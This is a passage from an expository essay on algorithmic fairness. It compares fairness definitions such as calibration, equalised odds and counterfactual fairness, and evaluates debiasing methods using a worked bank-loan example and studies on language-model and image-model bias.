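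Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that base rate tracking, too, is generally incompatible with equalised odds. For average scores, the arithmetic is the same as for the gap in flagging rates under equalised odds. If defaulters average x and repayers average y in both groups, the groups' averages differ by the gap in base rates times x − y. That equals the gap in base rates only if x − y is 1, so every defaulter must score 1 and every repayer 0.

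Hu examines a case that Eva used in 2022 to argue that fairness doesn't require calibration. A program scores drivers by their credit alone: 5% for good credit and 10% for bad. Young drivers have an accident rate of 3.75% whatever their credit. Old drivers have a rate of 2.5% with good credit and 5% with bad. If the four groups are the same size, young and old drivers have the same accident rate, 3.75%, and the same average score, 7.5%. Eva judges the program fair to both age groups because its mistakes cancel out. Hu doubts this. An old driver with good credit is safer than a young one with the same score, and gains nothing from the fact that old drivers with bad credit are treated leniently. Young drivers with bad credit can also complain, because their credit doubles their scores although it has no connection with how they drive.

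The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions the other half of Eva's idea, that groups with different risks should get different scores. Airport staff scan everyone's bags, even though some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden, and many people think the procedure is fair because everyone is screened.

### Error rates and equal concern

Calibration and base rate tracking are both about accuracy. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that equal accuracy on these measures concerns what to believe about a person, whereas complaints of unfairness are usually about what someone does. To act on a score, the bank must judge how bad a wrongful flag is compared with a missed defaulter, and Hellman thinks fairness requires it to make the same judgement for both groups. If the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between the groups,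 that is a sign that the bank may have judged them differently.

*Algorithmic fairness and resentment* (Babic and Johnson King, 2025) develops a related idea into a general theory, drawing on the philosopher P. F. Strawson's account of resentment as a response to someone's lack of goodwill. Babic and Johnson King argue that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people from one group relative to another, not on the outcomes for each group. They too compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups, and treat a difference as initial evidence of unequal care.

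A classifier can have the same ratio of wrong flags to misses in both groups when the ratio is computed from the number of people, but different ratios when it is computed from error rates. In the loan table, the classifier wrongly flags 80 people and misses 80 in group A, and wrongly flags 160 and misses 160 in group B, so the ratio of counts is 1 in both groups. Hedden's list uses the ratio of the two rates, which is 10/40, or 0.25, in group A and 26.7/40, or 0.67, in group B.

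Equal care can also produce unequal ratios under either version. In the earlier bell-curve example, the bank treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad in both groups. Per 1,000 applicants, it made about 24 wrongful flags and 162 misses in group A, and about 110 wrongful flags and 185 misses in group B. That is roughly one wrongful flag for every seven misses in group A, but more than four for every seven in group B. To lower group B's ratio to group A's, the bank would have to treat a wrongful flag as more serious in group B. Hellman acknowledges that the ratio depends on base rates, so she calls a difference suggestive, not proof. The cut-offs and base rates together are better evidence of how the bank weighs its mistakes than the ratio is.

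How much an error matters also depends on how the prediction is used. Castro imagines a program that offers free, optional anger management counselling to defendants with a high risk of violence. Men reoffend violently more often, so an accurate program will have a higher false positive rate for men, wrongly selecting a larger share of those who would not have reoffended. Few people would call that unfair to men, because they can turn the offer down. If a similar program decided who stays in jail before trial, and its makers equalised the false positive rates by setting a lower threshold for women, some women would go to jail to make the rates match. So equal false positive rates aren't always necessary or sufficient for fairness.

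### Similar individuals and imagined counterparts

Two other definitions try to avoid comparing group statistics. Individual fairness, proposed by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues in 2012, requires similar treatment for similar people. For any two applicants a and b, it requires

D(score of a, score of b) ≤ d(a, b)

where D measures how far apart their scores are and d measures how different the two applicants are in respects relevant to the task. If d is 0.1, for example, and D is just the gap between scores, the applicants' scores can't differ by more than 0.1.

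Which scores count as unfair then depends on d. In the earlier table of eight kinds of applicant, kind 7 has a missed payment, like kind 4, which defaulted, and another loan, like kind 3, which repaid. If missed payments matter more, kind 7 is similar to kind 4, and a low score for kind 7 is unfair to kind 4. If other loans matter more, kind 7 is similar to kind 3, and a high score for kind 7 is unfair to kind 7.

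Eva considers several ways to choose d. A second program could find the features that best predict default, but someone would have to check whether that program is fair, and using the similarity test for this would be circular. Equally accurate programs may also rely on different features. Applicants could choose the measure themselves, but an optimistic member of a minority might choose one that fails to detect racial bias. Human judges could choose it, but they have their own biases. Eva also endorses the philosopher Will Fleisher's more general objection that any choice of d involves a moral judgement about which features may count, and the definition doesn't provide that judgement.

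Eva thinks groups are easier to compare because they have base rates, but those rates depend on someone first deciding which groups to compare and what to record as a default. Averages can also hide errors within a group. If the bank swapped the scores of a reliable and an unreliable applicant in group B, the group's average wouldn't change. Eva accepts this and recommends using base rate tracking alongside other criteria.

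Counterfactual fairness, from Matt Kusner and colleagues, compares a person with an imagined person instead of a real one. A decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Applying this definition requires a causal model, a diagram with arrows showing what affects what and equations describing those effects. Castro gives the example of a law school that admits students on their grades and test scores. In the model, race, sex and knowledge of the law all affect grades and scores, but knowledge of the law doesn't depend on race or sex. Hanlon, a white man with a moderate knowledge of the law and an A− average, gets in. The model implies that a Black woman with the same knowledge would have a B+ average and be rejected, so the decision is counterfactually unfair.

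Castro gives counterexamples to counterfactual fairness too. Suppose an internship requires fluent Spanish and tests for it accurately, and every applicant has had a chance to study the language. A non-Hispanic applicant who didn't study fails, though a Hispanic counterpart who didn't study would have passed. The test violates counterfactual fairness but seems fair. Castro also imagines a program that satisfies the definition but seems unfair. It flags defendants who are both mischievous and knowledgeable about the law, and neither trait depends on race. Because of the way police choose whom to arrest, none of the white defendants it assesses know any law, so it flags only Black defendants, some of them innocent.

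It is also unclear which facts about a person should change when we imagine them in another group. If employers underpay group B, an applicant from that group might have earned more as a member of group A, so the bank would have to adjust the applicant's income before comparing the two cases. The Stanford entry describes a deeper objection from Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann. They argue that society steers men towards mathematics, so studying it may be part of what it means socially to be a man, and no one could then change a person's sex in the model while keeping their degree the same. Naftali Weinberger replies that the model can focus on signals of group membership. A researcher could, for instance, change only the name on an application. That would detect a bank that reacts to names, but not one that reacts to low wages caused by discrimination.

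### Applying a rule equally, and having the right rule

Castro has a general explanation for these failures. Every classifier follows a rule, such as "flag anyone who scores above 5", to carry out a more basic rule, such as "flag people whom the police will arrest again". The usual measures show whether the classifier applies the basic rule equally to everyone, which Castro calls formal fairness. They don't show whether the basic rule is good, or whether it further burdens people who are already worse off.

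Castro illustrates this with two imaginary programs. Astrolabe predicts rearrest and is calibrated by race: 20% of the people it rates low-risk and 80% of those it rates high-risk are arrested again, whether they are Black or white. But police arrest Black people more often for offences that both groups commit at the same rate, so Astrolabe overestimates how often Black defendants offend. Sextant corrects its scores for this. As a result, it is not calibrated for arrests, because Black defendants it rates low-risk are arrested more often than white defendants with the same rating. It would be strange to call Sextant unfair for that reason.

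Castro takes Sextant to show that fairness doesn't require calibration. A defender of calibration could answer that Sextant is calibrated if one measures it against offences instead of arrests. The defender could then keep the definition, but would have to concede that its result depends on the label. The explanation also fits some definitions better than others. Demographic parity doesn't take the basic rule into account, so it can't test whether the classifier applies that rule equally.

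### Three histories behind the same records

Disagreements about labels often rest on assumptions about how the records came about. *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes two. Under "what you see is what you get", the records show people roughly as they are, so the difference between 20% and 40% is a real difference between borrowers. Under "we're all equal", the groups are alike in what matters, and any difference in the records comes from how society treated or measured them. The first assumption makes it natural to require similar scores for people with similar records, while the second makes it natural to require equal shares.

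More records of the same kind can't settle which assumption is true. Take applicants with any given combination of features. Let r be the share whom the records list as defaulters, m the share who really defaulted, and e the share of repayers whom clerks list as defaulters by mistake. Then

r = m + (1 − m)e

A recorded default rate r is consistent with any true rate m up to r, if a share e = (r − m)/(1 − m) of repayers is wrongly listed as defaulters. If the records show a 40% default rate for group B, the true rate may be 40% with no errors, or 20% with a quarter of repayers wrongly listed.

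Mistaken records are only one reason why equal groups can have unequal data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) lists measurement errors and historical biases as separate reasons why learned predictions can go wrong. This distinction gives at least three possible histories for group B. Group A's default rate is 20% in all of them.

| History of group B | Recorded default rate | Actual default rate | Default rate if wages were fair |
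|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate records, no underpayment | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Clerks list a quarter of repayers as defaulters | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Accurate records, but employers underpay the group | 40% | 40% | 20% |

A score of 0.4 for everyone in group B is right in the first row and wrong in the second. In the third row it is right as a prediction, and the objection would be to basing decisions on it. But if the records are identical, any test that uses only those records, such as calibration, base rate tracking, equalised odds or demographic parity, gives the same result in every row.

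Other evidence, such as an audit of bank statements, might expose the clerks' mistakes, just as blood tests showed that medical costs understated Black patients' needs. A study of wages might reveal the underpayment. But someone who knew every number in the table would still have to decide which column the bank should act on.

### What every definition takes for granted

This suggests a general argument about what the definitions can show:

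1. To apply a fairness definition, someone has to supply labels, groups to compare, or a view of which differences between people are relevant, and usually more than one of these.
2. The definition doesn't show that those choices are right.
3. People who disagree about whether a classifier is biased often disagree about those very choices.
4. So in such disputes, applying a definition doesn't show who is right.

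Fairness definitions depend on different choices. Demographic parity requires groups but not labels, and it ignores any difference in default rates between groups. Calibration requires both groups and labels. Individual fairness requires a measure of similarity instead of groups.

A definition could avoid the problem if it included a justification for the labels and groups it uses, but none of these does. Sextant passes or fails calibration depending on the label. Emily's score is calibrated by race but not by sex. Eva's proposal to choose groups that matter for social, political and historical reasons is sensible, but the choice then depends on history and politics rather than on the fairness definition. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) found that people differ over which groups, if any, they consider historically marginalised,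 and suggests that this may explain why they also differ over programs that favour such groups.

The weakest part of the argument is its claim about what people disagree on, which holds only for some disputes. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) mentions that Amazon scrapped a CV-screening program after finding that it had a gender bias. If everyone agrees that a company should judge women and men by the same qualifications, and agrees on how to measure those qualifications, comparing the two groups can show whether such a program is biased. The argument shows only that fairness definitions can't identify biased classifiers when people dispute the inputs to those definitions.

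### Necessary conditions and evidence

A defender could say that this asks too much, because satisfying a definition might be necessary for fairness but not sufficient. Any classifier that violated the definition would then be unfair.

Even so, if fairness requires calibration for the right outcome and the right groups, a violation measured with arrests doesn't show that Sextant is unfair, because arrests may be the wrong outcome. Nor does passing a necessary test show that a classifier is fair. Narayanan describes a program that assessed job applicants by video and gave much higher scores to the same recording when testers digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. If it did this equally for every group, it could pass every group comparison and still be an absurd way to choose staff. Narayanan also observes that companies mostly use such tools for low-paid jobs and rarely for hiring the engineers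 who build them, a disparity that comparing groups within one system can't detect.

The more modest reply is that violating a fairness criterion is evidence of bias. Hedden accepts that the ten rejected criteria may provide some evidence, Castro recommends using the measures as rough guides, and Narayanan regards them as diagnostics at best and opposes imposing them as constraints. This view is compatible with the argument above and explains why ProPublica's figures were worth publishing even though they didn't prove its charge of bias.

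The strength of the evidence depends on how often fair classifiers would show the same gap. Suppose that 90% of classifiers that wrong group B have a large gap in false positive rates, and that 80% of those that don't wrong it also have one because base rates differ. Finding the gap then multiplies the odds that the classifier wrongs group B by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which makes it very weak evidence. If the groups had equal base rates and similar records, perhaps only 10% of the fair classifiers would have such a gap, and finding it would multiply the odds by 9. These percentages are invented. Estimating real ones would require first sorting some classifiers into those that wrong group B and those that don't, using a standard other than the gap itself.

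## What debiasing methods change in a classifier

Suppose the bank wants to close the gap in its false positive rates. It can change the records before training, the training itself, or the flags afterwards. *Debiasing classifiers* (Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues, 2020) describes these as the traditional categories of debiasing methods. Software packages from IBM, Microsoft and Amazon offer many of these methods.

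### Reweighting the records

A method called reweighing changes how much each record counts in training. It aims at demographic parity, and a record's weight depends only on its label and group:

weight = P(label) × P(group) / P(label and group)

The numerator is how common the combination would be if default were unrelated to group, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Suppose the bank trains on its 2,000 applicants, of whom 30% default and half belong to group A. If default and group were unrelated, defaulters from group A would make up 15% of the records, but they make up only 10%, so each counts one and a half times.

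| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, defaulters | 200 | 1.5 | 300 |
| Group A, repayers | 800 | 0.875 | 700 |
| Group B, defaulters | 400 | 0.75 | 300 |
| Group B, repayers | 600 | 1.167 | 700 |

Both groups now have a weighted default rate of 30%, so a learner given only an applicant's group scores everyone 0.3. In the earlier postcode example, the weighted default rate is also 30% in both districts, so the postcode is no longer useful as a proxy, as it still was after the group label was deleted.

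Other features can still separate the groups. Suppose 20% of group A and 60% of group B have low incomes, and low earners default more often in both groups. A learner trained on the weighted records may still flag every low earner, and so flag three times as large a share of group B as of group A. Agrawal and colleagues also show that similar weights can target one of the two error rates, but no single set of weights works for equalised odds, because each error rate needs its own set.

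### Adding a penalty or an adversary to training

The bank could instead keep the records as they are and change what training minimises. For example, it could add a penalty for the gap between the groups' average scores:

total = average squared error + λ × (gap in average scores)²

The number λ sets how much accuracy the bank will give up for a smaller gap. If the classifier's only input is each applicant's group, the best scores are as follows.

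| λ | Score for group A | Score for group B | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.2000 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2025 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.2064 |
| Very large | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.2100 |

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, replaced the fixed penalty with a second program, the adversary, which tries to guess each person's group from the classifier's score. If the score doesn't help it guess, the score contains no information about the group, and the classifier satisfies demographic parity. For equalised odds, the adversary also gets the true label, so the score must not reveal anything about the group beyond what the label already does. Each round of training has four steps:

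1. Adjust the adversary's weights so that it guesses groups better.
2. Work out which change to the classifier's weights would most reduce its prediction error.
3. Remove any part of that change that would help the adversary.
4. Add a further change that makes the adversary's guesses worse.

Zhang and colleagues tested adversarial training on an artificial example. Each person belongs to group 0 or group 1, and the program receives the group, r, and a measurement, u, which is one unit higher on average in group 1. Ordinary training produced a score that rose with 0.7u + 0.7r. With an adversary, the score rose with 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The weight on r became negative because subtracting r cancels the average difference in u. Two people with the same measurement still get different scores if they belong to different groups. If the program had ignored r, the groups' average scores would still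 have differed.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the method achieves the chosen equality if both programs converge and their losses have a mathematically convenient shape. They acknowledge that neural networks mostly don't meet these conditions. In a test on census income data, they still brought the groups' error rates to within 1% of each other.

### Adjusting the flags afterwards

A bank that bought its classifier from another company may be unable to retrain it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows how to impose equalised odds on a finished classifier. The new decision may depend only on the old flag, the applicant's group and chance. Four numbers therefore describe every possible adjustment: the probability that the new decision flags an applicant, for previously flagged and unflagged applicants in each group. Linear programming, a standard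 optimisation method, finds the four numbers that give both groups the same error rates at the lowest expected loss.

In the loan example, the classifier wrongly flags 10% of repayers in group A and 26.7% in group B, and misses 40% of defaulters in both. Random changes can make decisions in group A as inaccurate as those in group B, but they can't make decisions in group B as accurate as those in group A. The bank can therefore match group B's error rates by keeping the classifier's decision for two thirds of group A, flagging 20% of the group at random and clearing 13.3% at random. The new rates in group A are:

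False positive rate: 2/3 × 10% + 20% = 26.7%

Share of defaulters flagged: 2/3 × 60% + 20% = 60%

| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B (unchanged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers wrongly flagged | 80 | 213 | 160 |
| Defaulters missed | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Precision | 60% | 36% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 70.7% | 68% |

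The classifier now satisfies equalised odds but no longer satisfies predictive parity. On average, the adjustment flags 144 reliable applicants from group A whom the classifier had cleared, clears about 11 whom the classifier had wrongly flagged, and leaves nobody in group B better off.

The costs of the two mistakes determine whether this is the best adjustment. If, as before, a wrongful flag costs the bank 1 unit and a missed defaulter costs 4, the adjustment raises the total cost from 1,200 to 1,333 units, and no other adjustment that satisfies equalised odds costs less. If the two mistakes cost the same, the cheapest such adjustment would be to flag nobody, which makes 600 mistakes, whereas this one makes 613.

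Hardt and colleagues prove that adjusting the output loses nothing compared with other methods if the bank starts from ideal scores, meaning the exact default rate for each combination of features and group. Real scores are less accurate. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues showed that a correction after training can be far from the best possible result, and concluded that the requirement should be part of the training. Finding the best classifier under that requirement is computationally intractable, so they proposed a looser requirement that makes learning tractable.

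### Levelling down

Levelling down means making some people worse off for the sake of equality, without helping anyone else. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods do this because they measure only the gap between groups and not how well each group fares. They object that levelling down harms people needlessly where accuracy is valuable in itself, as in medicine, and that it wastes an opportunity to help disadvantaged groups.

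In *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) trained four types of model to predict urinary tract infections in young children, then retrained them with a constraint that pushed error rates for Black children and other children closer together. The gap shrank in every model, but in the neural network it shrank because the model now missed almost every infection in both groups. The network had detected 52% of infections before the constraint and detected about 1% after. Its accuracy fell only from 75% to 64%, roughly what a program would score if it never predicted an infection.

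Hardt and colleagues defend equalised odds by arguing that it makes the decision-maker bear the losses from poor predictions about a disadvantaged group, and so encourages it to collect better data. In the loan example, the bank's costs do rise, but the additional reliable applicants refused in group A also lose out, and they have no control over what data the bank collects.

Besides levelling down, the bank could meet equalised odds in this example by making the same adjustment and then clearing half of all flags at random. The table compares this with two other options.

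| Change | Repayers flagged, A | Repayers flagged, B | Defaulters missed | Cost to the bank | Equalised odds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 160 | 240 | 1,200 | No |
| Randomise some decisions in A | 213 | 160 | 240 | 1,333 | Yes |
| The same, then clear half of all flags | 107 | 80 | 420 | 1,867 | Yes |
| Clear a quarter of B's flags | 80 | 120 | 300 | 1,400 | No |
| Better data about B | 80 | 60 | 240 | 1,100 | Yes |

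Clearing half of all flags helps reliable applicants in group B, but the bank misses many more defaulters. The optimisation avoids this because it minimises the bank's costs regardless of who benefits.

Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend setting a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equality. Clearing a quarter of group B's flags follows this proposal, with the standard that no group may have a false positive rate above 20%. Another 40 reliable applicants in group B get loans, and nobody in group A loses one. The groups remain unequal, and this costs the bank more than levelling down would.

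The last row assumes that new information lets the bank separate group B's defaulters from its repayers as well as it does group A's. This would help 100 reliable applicants and save the bank money, apart from the cost of collecting the data. Levelling down is therefore an objection to some ways of equalising error rates, not to the aim itself. But the bank can do this only if such information exists.

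### Who gains and who loses in practice

Earlier studies of image and text classifiers found levelling down, but results for tables of personal records, such as the bank's, look different. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight debiasing methods on 44 tasks, such as predicting credit, income and rearrest, running each method 20 times per task. Thirty-two of the tasks had two groups, which gives 256 combinations of method and task. The table shows how often each rate changed by a statistically significant amount.

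| | Rose | No clear change | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable decisions, better-off group | 19 | 104 | 133 |
| Favourable decisions, worse-off group | 164 | 84 | 8 |
| Favourable decisions for qualified people, better-off group | 19 | 107 | 130 |
| Favourable decisions for qualified people, worse-off group | 142 | 103 | 11 |

Chen and colleagues call this pattern zero-sum, though the gains and losses can differ in size. They suggest that image classifiers behave differently because these models can fit their training data almost perfectly under a fairness constraint and then fail on new images.

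They also count every favourable decision as a benefit, including those for people who don't qualify. A method that adjusts outputs to equalise error rates raised the rate of favourable decisions in the worse-off group from 60.5% to 63.1% among qualified people, and from 22.9% to 28.7% among unqualified people. If the decision is about a loan, some of the unqualified people may take on debts they can't repay.

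To avoid taking anything from the better-off group, Chen and colleagues applied the best-performing method, MirrorFair, only to the worse-off group. That group kept its gains, and in 28 of the 32 tasks accuracy did not differ significantly from when they applied MirrorFair to everyone. But the gap in favourable decisions was significantly larger in 16 tasks and smaller in only one. The approach also raises the overall rate of favourable decisions by about one percentage point, so it wouldn't work for a bank with a fixed number of loans to give.

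### Results that change with the sample

A debiasing method may equalise groups in the training records but not among new applicants. In 2020, Agrawal and colleagues tested three methods on nine datasets, dividing each dataset into training and test records in 100 different ways. The same method on the same dataset could make the classifier fairer with one division and less fair with another. In 12 of the 27 combinations of method and dataset, applying the method at partial strength produced a fairer classifier than applying it fully.

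Some of this was predictable because the methods and the measurements didn't always match. Reweighing, for example, is meant to achieve demographic parity, but none of the nine experiments measured it. The third method, which Agrawal and colleagues designed to target whatever they were measuring, didn't work consistently either.

They trace the instability to the size of the groups. A fairness measure compares rates between groups, and a rate calculated from few people is imprecise. If the bank tests its classifier on 600 repayers from group B, the false positive rate of 26.7% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. With 30 repayers, the standard error is about 8 points, so chance alone could make a debiased classifier look much better or worse than it is. Because minorities are smaller groups, this problem will often be worst for the people debiasing is meant to help.

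### Associations that survive removal

Debiasing can also succeed on the chosen measure but leave the same information elsewhere. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a method for removing gender from word embeddings like those Caliskan and colleagues tested. They found the direction that separates words like "he" from words like "she", and set every supposedly neutral word to zero along it. "Nurse" was then no closer to "she" than to "he". Another team trained embeddings that kept most of the gender information in a single number, which users could delete.

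Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested both methods in *Lipstick on a Pig*. They took the words with the strongest gender associations before debiasing and checked whether a program could still tell the "male" words from the "female" ones afterwards. In one test, the program sorted 1,000 words into two clusters without being told their gender. In the other, it learned from 1,000 labelled words and classified 4,000 more.

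| | Clusters match gender | Correct classifications |
|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues' method, before | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues' method, after | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| Gender in one number, before | 100% | 98.7% |
| Gender in one number, after | 85.6% | 96.5% |

The associations survived because the methods barely changed how similar neutral words were to each other. "Nurse" was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the he–she direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but doesn't determine it. A program that screens CVs could therefore still learn to prefer words associated with men, even if it never used a word like "he".

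The experiments show that this could happen, but they don't measure how often it does or how much harm it causes. It would also be hard to remove every trace of gender from "nurse" and "receptionist" without losing the information that both are jobs in which people look after others or deal with the public. Zhang and colleagues' adversary, which relied on the same direction, had mixed results. The top answer for the word that relates to "doctor" as "she" relates to "he" was "nurse" both before and after debiasing, but further down the list, "obstetrician" and "surgeon" replaced "nanny" and "maid".

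### Whether reducing one bias raises others

Language models have associations with many groups at once, so a change aimed at gender may affect religion or race. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four debiasing techniques to ten models. They targeted gender, race, religion or profession in turn, which made 160 experiments, and measured all four each time. The test gives a model a sentence with three possible continuations: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that is irrelevant. The overall score is

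coherence × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

Coherence is the percentage of items on which the model scores a relevant continuation higher than the irrelevant one, and S is the percentage on which it scores the stereotype higher than its opposite. A perfect model has a coherence of 100 and an S of 50.

The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of experiments. Scores for the other biases got significantly worse in 31.5% of the measurements. The score also falls when a model becomes less coherent, so stereotyping did not necessarily increase in all of those measurements. For example, if a model's coherence falls from 90 to 75 and its S falls from 60 to 55, the model is less stereotyped, but its score drops from 72 to 67.5.

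The techniques also often failed to reduce the bias they targeted. The most successful, which edits a model's weights, reduced S for the targeted bias in 72.5% of runs. The other three did so in 35% to 45% of runs, no better than if they had moved S up or down at random. The study is therefore better evidence that these techniques are unreliable than that successful debiasing worsens other biases.

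In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) got a clearer improvement on their target. They trained three models on questions about gender, using pairs of good and bad answers. In one question, parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model has to say who is a good teacher. Without more information, the right answer is "not answerable". Another version adds that one teacher has more experience and better reviews.

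After training, overall accuracy improved for every attribute tested, including age, race and religion. But when the text didn't contain enough information to answer the question, all three models became less accurate on physical appearance, and one also became less accurate on sexual orientation and disability. Most of the gains came from questions that the text did answer, possibly because the training made the models more likely to pick a person, which helps when there is evidence and hurts when there isn't. For one model, Mistral 7B, some of the improvement also came from giving answers in the required format more often.

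In other experiments, debiasing also reduced bias in categories it did not target. In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026), training against gender and race stereotypes also changed scores for nationality, religion, socioeconomic status and physical appearance, mostly for the better. The score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model prefers the stereotyped sentence, and the ideal is 50. It fell from 60.5 to 51.9 for BERT, a widely used language model, and from 58.2 to 46.2 for a smaller version, which then preferred the stereotyped sentence slightly less than half the time. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) studied models that write by filling in gaps in a text instead of adding one word at a time. Debiasing lowered their average bias across 11 categories, but bias generally remained highest for age, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and disability.

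Reducing one bias can therefore increase another, depending on the method and on what the researchers measure. Chand's and Paraschou's teams tested models from 2024 or earlier with at most 8 billion weights. Chand's team found that smaller models generally lost more coherence, so the same changes may do less damage to larger models.

### Targets that nobody defends

Programs that generate images raise a further problem because the right output is often unclear. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, reviewed research from 2022 to 2025. Some studies aimed for equal numbers of men and women, while others tried to match employment statistics. Smith and colleagues found that researchers largely didn't defend these targets. Many also didn't specify how close a program had to get to count as fair, so they could present any reduction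 in the gap as success.

In one study in the review, women made up about 10% of the people in a program's pictures of engineers, compared with 25% in its training data. Women make up about 15% of US engineers, according to the labour statistics cited earlier. If debiasing raised the share in the pictures to 25%, it would match the training data, exceed the real share by about 10 points and fall 25 points short of equality. Whether that is too little correction or too much depends on what the pictures are for. A textbook publisher might want to show children that anyone can become an engineer, while a historian illustrating a particular workplace would want to know who worked there.

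Smith and colleagues also found no standard way to test debiasing methods for side effects, such as worse images or images that ignore part of the request. The simplest method adds words like "female" to a request before the program processes it, which can change the mix of people in the images without changing the program's associations.

### When accuracy and equality improve together

A fairness constraint rules out some of the classifiers that training could otherwise choose. If training had already found the most accurate classifier for the applicants and outcome in question, adding a constraint could not improve accuracy and might reduce it. When accuracy and equality both improve, either the original classifier was not the most accurate one available, or the researchers are testing on different cases or against a different outcome.

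In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to read handwritten digits, using images in which each digit nearly always had its own colour. The networks learned to rely on colour because it was easier to learn than shape. When 99.5% of the training images followed the pattern, networks trained in the ordinary way were only 35.3% accurate on test images where colour was unrelated to the digit.

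One debiasing method trains two networks at once. The first concentrates on easy examples and so learns to identify digits by colour. The second gives extra weight to examples the first gets wrong, which are mostly digits in unusual colours. The second network classified 63.4% of the test images correctly. On images coloured like the training set, a program using only colour would be right about 99.5% of the time. Debiasing improved accuracy here because the link between colour and digit in the training set did not hold in the test images.

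Removing the colour pattern from the training data improved accuracy more than the debiasing method did. When 99% of the training images followed the pattern, accuracy was 50.3% with ordinary training and 74.0% with the debiasing method. A network trained on images without the pattern reached 96.4%.

The health program described earlier improved on both counts for a different reason: its new label measured need better than cost had. Neither explanation applies to a bank whose labels are correct and whose future applicants resemble its past ones. If group B does default more often, equalising the groups' flagging rates will usually make the bank's predictions somewhat less accurate, unless the bank finds more informative features.

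A constraint can also leave accuracy almost unchanged because there was little to correct. Anderson and Visweswaran applied their constraint to models that predict serious bleeding in patients on blood thinners, and accuracy didn't change in any of the four types of model. Before the constraint, the gap in error rates was at most 7.7 percentage points, compared with 29 to 54 points for the infection models. The bleeding results may also be too optimistic. The reported precision and recall imply that about half the test cases involved a serious bleed, although only 2.3% of patients had one, so the test data must have been rebalanced.

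## What "debiased" can coherently mean

A bank that has used one of these methods might say that its classifier is now debiased. The bank could mean at least five things, and all but the first are achievable.

| What "debiased" might mean | Coherent? | What the bank must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Free of all bias | No | No specification would help |
| Free of a particular measurement or sampling error | Yes | The target, the population and the error |
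| Meets a fairness standard | Yes | The standard, groups, label, population, threshold and permitted gap |
| Less unjust in its effects | Yes | The alternative, the people affected and a view of what justice requires |
| Has a different bias, judged better | Yes | Both biases and the reason for preferring one |

### Removing all bias

A classifier learned from examples can't be free of inductive bias, and giving up learning wouldn't remove social bias. Even if the bank knew exactly who would default, it would flag 20% of group A and 40% of group B, which is a social bias in the neutral sense. While the default rates differ, no classifier can both match them and flag the two groups at the same rate.

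The bank might mean only that its classifier has no objectionable bias, which is possible if the norms that apply to lending don't conflict. But the bank would have to say which norms those are, and it would then be claiming that the classifier meets a standard.

### Removing a particular error

The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* points out that whether a measurement is biased depends on what it is used to measure. An SAT score is an unbiased measure of how well someone takes the SAT, but it may be a biased measure of how well they will do at college. Similarly, the clerks' labels perfectly record what the clerks wrote, and they are biased only if the bank treats them as a record of who repaid.

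Once the bank has named its target, it can sometimes remove an error completely. Suppose it kept the records of all 200 defaulters in group A but randomly deleted half the records of the 800 repayers. The remaining records show a default rate of 33.3%. Counting each remaining repayer twice brings the rate back to 20%.

*Fighting Selection Bias in Statistical Learning* (2021) describes a general version of this correction for data from several skewed sources. The analyst must know exactly how each source distorts the sample, and the sources must overlap enough and together include every kind of case the classifier will be used on. If the bank wrongly believed it had kept only one repayer in ten, it would estimate the default rate at 4.8%, further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. And if it has always refused a certain kind of applicant, it has no repayment records from such applicants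 to weight more heavily.

Correcting one error can also introduce another. *The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) describes a dataset with too few low-income households. If researchers add more from a single convenient region, the dataset has the right mix of incomes but describes poor households in only one place.

Statisticians already use "debiased" in this limited way. *Orthogonalized Kernel Debiased Machine Learning for Multimodal Data Analysis* (2021) considers an estimator that uses only one of several available kinds of data. Debiasing removes the bias caused by an error in the model, but the estimator remains biased because it ignores the other data. It can be both debiased and biased because the two words refer to different errors.

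### Meeting a fairness standard

The bank might instead mean that its classifier satisfies a fairness definition. For example, a complete claim would be that, with a threshold of 0.5, the shares of groups A and B that the classifier flags will differ by at most 2 percentage points among next year's applicants.

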